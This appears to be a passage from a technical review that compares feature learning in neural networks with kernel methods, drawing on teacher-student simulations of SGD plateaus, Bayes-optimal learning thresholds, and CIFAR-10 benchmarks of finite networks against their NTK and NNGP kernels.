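Many of the theorems guarantee an advantage only in dimensions far beyond those of any real dataset. Simulations can test whether the mechanism in a proof also occurs at ordinary sizes, because the experimenter knows the target and can check which parts of it the network has learned. Nobody knows the target for real images, so comparisons on them can show that networks predict better than kernels, but not that the mechanism in a proof is the reason.

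### The plateau in 30 dimensions

Li and colleagues simulated their orthonormal target with equal output weights, d = 30, 10,000 examples and a learner with 100 neurons. The errors in orders 0 and 2 quickly fell below 0.1. After a long plateau, the errors in order 4 and above fell below 0.01. This is the sequence that the proof describes. (These values are probably the lengths of the tensor errors rather than parts of the squared loss, since the label's variance at d = 30 is only about 0.012.)

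With 60 neurons, training got stuck. The order-0 error fell below 0.01, but the errors in orders 2, 4 and 6 were still above 0.1 after 100,000 steps. The learner therefore needs some spare neurons, but 100 is far fewer than the proof requires.

The simulation tests the mechanism but not the separation from kernels. It includes no kernel method, and it uses only one value of the dimension d, so it can't show how the final loss changes with d. The learner also has absolute-value neurons instead of ReLUs, which removes the linear part of the problem.

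### How the plateau grows with width

In *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) estimate how long such a plateau lasts as the network grows. The teacher and student each have P neurons, with P proportional to d. The teacher's weights are random, all output weights are equal and fixed, and the student trains by online SGD.

The simulations track the overlap (roughly the cosine) between every student neuron and every teacher neuron. Early in training, a histogram of all P² overlaps looks Gaussian, and no student neuron stands out as the partner of any teacher neuron. If the overlaps stay jointly Gaussian, a few averages are enough to describe the training. The loss predicted by the resulting equations closely matches the simulated loss up to the plateau, for example with P = 400 and d = 100.

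At the plateau, the student has learned the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher, which a kernel method can also learn from about d² examples. The student predicts worse than that kernel method because its own higher-degree part is still unrelated to the teacher's. This adds as much error as not having learned the teacher's higher-degree part, so the formula for the plateau loss has a factor of 2. For ReLU neurons, the plateau loss is about 0.023, compared with 0.011 for the best quadratic predictor. On these targets, SGD overtakes kernel methods only after the plateau.

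The plateau ends when individual student neurons align with individual teacher neurons, which Zhou and colleagues call specialisation. Let r be the lowest degree above 2 in the activation's Hermite expansion, so r is 4 for a ReLU and 3 for tanh. With a fixed learning rate, they predict that specialisation takes a number of steps proportional to

P^(1+r/2) / (log P)^((r−2)/2).

Doubling both the width and the dimension therefore makes a ReLU network's plateau almost 8 times as long. In simulations with r from 3 to 6 and networks of up to P = d = 560, the measured times followed this formula.

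For much larger networks, the learning rate must be smaller to limit SGD noise, and the predicted number of examples is then about P^r, up to logarithms. A single neuron learning a single-neuron teacher needs only about d^(r−1) examples, so learning the wide teacher requires an additional factor of P.

These predictions come from non-rigorous methods of statistical physics. The Gaussian assumption is unproved, and so is a further assumption that the learned quadratic part keeps suppressing gradient noise. The simulations support both, but only up to a few hundred neurons.

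They also show that many ReLU students point in exactly the opposite direction to their teacher neuron. A reversed student fits the even-degree terms equally well but gets the linear part wrong, and it stays stuck when the output weights are fixed. This failure cannot occur with the absolute-value target of Li and colleagues, because an absolute-value neuron computes the same function in either direction.

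### The best possible learner and a network trained with Adam

Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, ask how much any learner could learn from n noisy examples, regardless of computing time. Their ideal learner knows everything about the teacher except its hidden weights and averages the predictions of all possible teachers, weighting each by how well it fits the data. The teacher again has P neurons, with P proportional to d, and its activation has no degree-2 part.

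They predict that the ideal learner can recover the direction of a neuron with output weight a only once

n a² / (d (V + ε))

exceeds a threshold that depends on the activation. Here V is the variance of the label noise and ε is the learner's current error. As n grows, the directions cross this threshold one after another, from the largest output weight to the smallest, and the error drops at each crossing.

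If the j-th output weight is proportional to j^(−β) with β above 1/2, the learner can recover about (n/d)^(1/(2β)) directions, and the error falls like n^(−(2β−1)/(2β)). With β = 1, quadrupling the data doubles the number of recoverable directions and halves the error. Once the learner has recovered every direction, the error falls like 1/n.

Before that point, the exponent of n matches the one Ren, Nichani and colleagues proved for online SGD, although the two results cover somewhat different activations. If the prediction is right, more computing time can't improve the exponent, but it can greatly reduce the number of examples needed to get started, since the ideal learner needs a number proportional to d for each direction, while the SGD theorem requires at least d³.

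This derivation is also non-rigorous. It uses the cavity method, which isolates one neuron and treats the others as Gaussian noise. Monte Carlo simulations of the ideal learner at d = 200 and P = 100 agree with the predicted errors. But Nguyen and Barbier started these simulations with the recoverable neurons at their true values, so the runs don't test which neurons are recoverable.

They also trained ordinary networks with Adam, a widely used variant of SGD, on a 100-neuron teacher in 200 dimensions with β = 1. At 40,000 examples, a student narrower than the teacher had a lower test error than one of equal width. The full-width student used its extra neurons to fit noise in directions that could not be recovered from the data. When the student's width was close to the number of recoverable directions, its error fell at nearly the predicted rates. At the largest sample sizes, it still missed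 about 5% of the directions, those with the smallest weights. Either the training procedure or a real limit on efficient algorithms could explain this.

The benefit of narrow students is consistent with the need for spare neurons in Li and colleagues' simulation, where the labels had no noise and the difficulty was training getting stuck, not overfitting. Nguyen and Barbier tested no student network wider than its teacher, so their experiments provide little evidence about overparameterised learners.

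For teachers with two hidden layers, each with width proportional to d, the same kind of calculation predicts that nothing is recoverable until n is proportional to d times the width of the first layer. The first layer and the strongest features of the second then become recoverable together in a single jump. The layer-by-layer learning in many three-layer theorems may therefore come from the algorithms they analyze rather than from the order in which information becomes available as n grows.

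### The residual network against kernels and plain networks

Allen-Zhu and Li compared several methods on the type of target in their residual-network theorem. The input is 30 random signs and the label has 15 entries. The base signal F consists of the products x₁x₂, x₃x₄, …, x₂₉x₃₀. The composite signal, scaled by α = 0.3, is the product of the first four of these, x₁x₂⋯x₈, with an alternating sign across the entries. A predictor that learns F perfectly and ignores the composite signal has a squared error of 15 × 0.3² = 1.35, so a method with a lower error must have learned some of the composite signal.

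One experiment trained all layers on 500 examples, and another trained only the hidden layers on 1,000. Each method was run at many widths, learning rates and weight penalties, and its best result was reported. Only the three-layer residual network got below 1.35. Two kernel methods, the NTK and training the output layer alone, did much worse even at large widths. Plain two-layer and three-layer networks also failed to learn the composite signal.

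The kernels' failure was predictable from the counting argument. There are 5,852,925 products of 8 signs out of 30, so a kernel that treats all coordinates alike captures at most 0.02% of the composite signal from 1,000 examples. The residual network's success is more informative, because the theorem requires a far smaller α and gives no useful guarantee for 500 examples. Allen-Zhu and Li had no theorem separating residual from plain networks, so the gap between them is an empirical finding.

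### SGD and the network with small weights

In Allen-Zhu and Li's other simulation, where SGD never found a network with small weights, the label is a product of 6 signs. They obtained the small-weight solution by training a 200-neuron network on only the 6 relevant coordinates, then setting its weights on all other coordinates to zero. Its mean squared error is at most 0.12, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. So SGD can find a good network when it is run on only the relevant coordinates.

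Without that help, the lowest error they reached with d = 40 and 5,000 examples was 0.69, across widths from 200 to 100,000. With d = 100 and 50,000 examples, it was 0.98.

Even the poor result at d = 40, which misses the best solution, beats any kernel that treats all coordinates alike. With 5,000 examples, such a kernel has an error of at least 0.998, because there are 3,838,380 possible products of 6 of the 40 signs.

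### The early gap on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. In 2019, Allen-Zhu and Li motivated their theorem with published test accuracies of 96% for a residual network, 85% for kernels built from random features and 77% for the NTK. They suggested, as an analogy, that the base signal F could stand for what kernels learn and the composite signal for the residual network's additional 11 percentage points over the random-feature kernels.

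The accuracies come from methods that differ in architecture, preprocessing and training, and each of these can change accuracy by several points. They therefore don't show that a residual network first learns what a kernel can learn and then builds on it.

### Comparing each network with its own kernel

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues made a much fairer comparison in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020). For each architecture, they trained a finite network and computed the kernels of its infinitely wide version, using the same squared loss for both. They tested both the NTK and the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel, which corresponds to training only the output layer of an infinitely wide network.

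The table lists the study's best kernel accuracy for each architecture, which came from averaging kernel predictors fitted to shifted and mirrored copies of the images. The last column describes the comparison under basic training, with a small learning rate and no weight penalty.

| Architecture | NTK | NNGP | Finite network under basic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 61.5% | 62.4% | Worse than its kernels |
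| Convolutional, without pooling | 70.5% | 73.2% | Worse than its kernels |
| Convolutional, with average pooling | 83.7% | 84.8% | Better than its kernels |

Fully connected networks, the type in most of the theorems, did not beat their kernels on CIFAR-10. Larger learning rates, weight penalties and early stopping did not change this. Averaging several trained networks closed the gap, so most of the disadvantage came from the randomness of the starting weights. The theorems concern particular targets and mostly isotropic inputs, so these results do not contradict them. But they show that learning features does not give networks an advantage on every task, which fits what Ghorbani and colleagues found: kernels do well when images vary most in informative directions.

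With pooling, the network was more accurate than the kernel, but better image preprocessing narrowed the gap to one or two points. Averaging several of these networks still clearly beat the best kernels. Without pooling, combining a weight penalty with early stopping raised the finite network's accuracy by 10 to 15 points, enough to overtake its kernels. Training choices that move a network away from the kernel regime can therefore matter as much as the architecture.

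According to Salesforce's summary, linearised finite networks approximate trained networks poorly at the large learning rates common in practice. Lee and colleagues found that slow optimisation can be part of the reason. Their linearised network with pooling reached only about 70% test accuracy after more than 10 million steps, well below the infinite-width kernel, and its training accuracy was still under 90%. A low score for a linearised network is therefore not always evidence that fixed features are inadequate.

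### Larger kernels and later comparisons

Kernels have also improved since 2019. In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) expanded the CIFAR-10 training set twentyfold with altered copies of its images and reached 91.2% accuracy, a record for a pure kernel method. This cut the error from 15% in the early comparison to 8.8%, still above the 4% of the 2019 residual network.

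They also trained kernels on up to five million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. The error fell as a power of the number of examples over four to five orders of magnitude, and it fell faster for kernels of more elaborate architectures. A smooth power law alone is therefore not a sign of feature learning. Storing the kernel for five million images takes about 100 terabytes. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, their best accuracy was 44.7%.

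Later work casts doubt on whether the NTK describes practical networks. In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) found that adding a layer affected a network's prediction error differently from that of the corresponding NTK. They also found that a kernel that ignores training of the hidden layers predicted almost as well as the NTK, much as Lee and colleagues had found with the NNGP. These results do not contradict the equivalence theorem, which applies to very wide networks trained in a particular way.

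*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which networks with fixed random features followed the scaling laws predicted for linear models, but did not match the best accuracy that feature-learning networks achieved with the same amount of computation. This is evidence that learned features have a general advantage, but it does not support any particular explanation of that advantage.

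### Experiments that track features during training

To connect a benchmark result with a theorem, an experiment has to measure what happens inside the network. Lee and colleagues provide an example with convolutional networks, whose shared weights should help them recognise shifted objects. In the kernel limit without pooling, this weight sharing provably has no effect on predictions. When the researchers shifted the test images, a wide convolutional network without pooling lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one, while a narrow network trained with a weight penalty lost it much more slowly. Leaving the kernel regime therefore made the network better at tolerating shifts, an ability that none of the separation theorems describes.

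Another approach is to track the kernel during training. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel at the Edge of Stability* (2025) does this for several architectures, including a four-layer fully connected network and a vision transformer, on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. Such measurements can show how far training moves a network from its initial kernel, but interpreting them requires distinguishing a kernel that only grows from one that changes direction in response to the data.

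Even a change of direction need not improve predictions. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, prove this for networks without nonlinear activations, after a single gradient step. In the infinite-width limit, the step changes a layer's kernel matrix K on the training inputs to

K + c K y yᵀ K,

where y is the vector of labels and c grows with the step size and with the layer's depth. The new kernel clearly depends on the labels. But ridge regression with it gives exactly the old prediction multiplied by a constant of at least one.

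If the inputs are isotropic, this never beats the original kernel with a well-chosen ridge penalty. It can help if the inputs vary much more in one direction and that direction is aligned closely enough with the target. In one case where the advantage is guaranteed, the variance is 11 in that direction and 1 in all others. They also simulated this case with 5,000 dimensions and 1,000 examples. Structured inputs can make learned features more useful here, whereas they reduced the network's advantage in the results of Ghorbani and colleagues. The settings differ because the target here is linear and the original kernel can already represent it.

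Tracking a kernel is weaker evidence than tracking overlaps with a known teacher. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt could see each student neuron align with its matching teacher neuron because they had built the teacher themselves. They describe it as an open challenge to recognise the same stages from a network's own representations and responses when the teacher is unknown.
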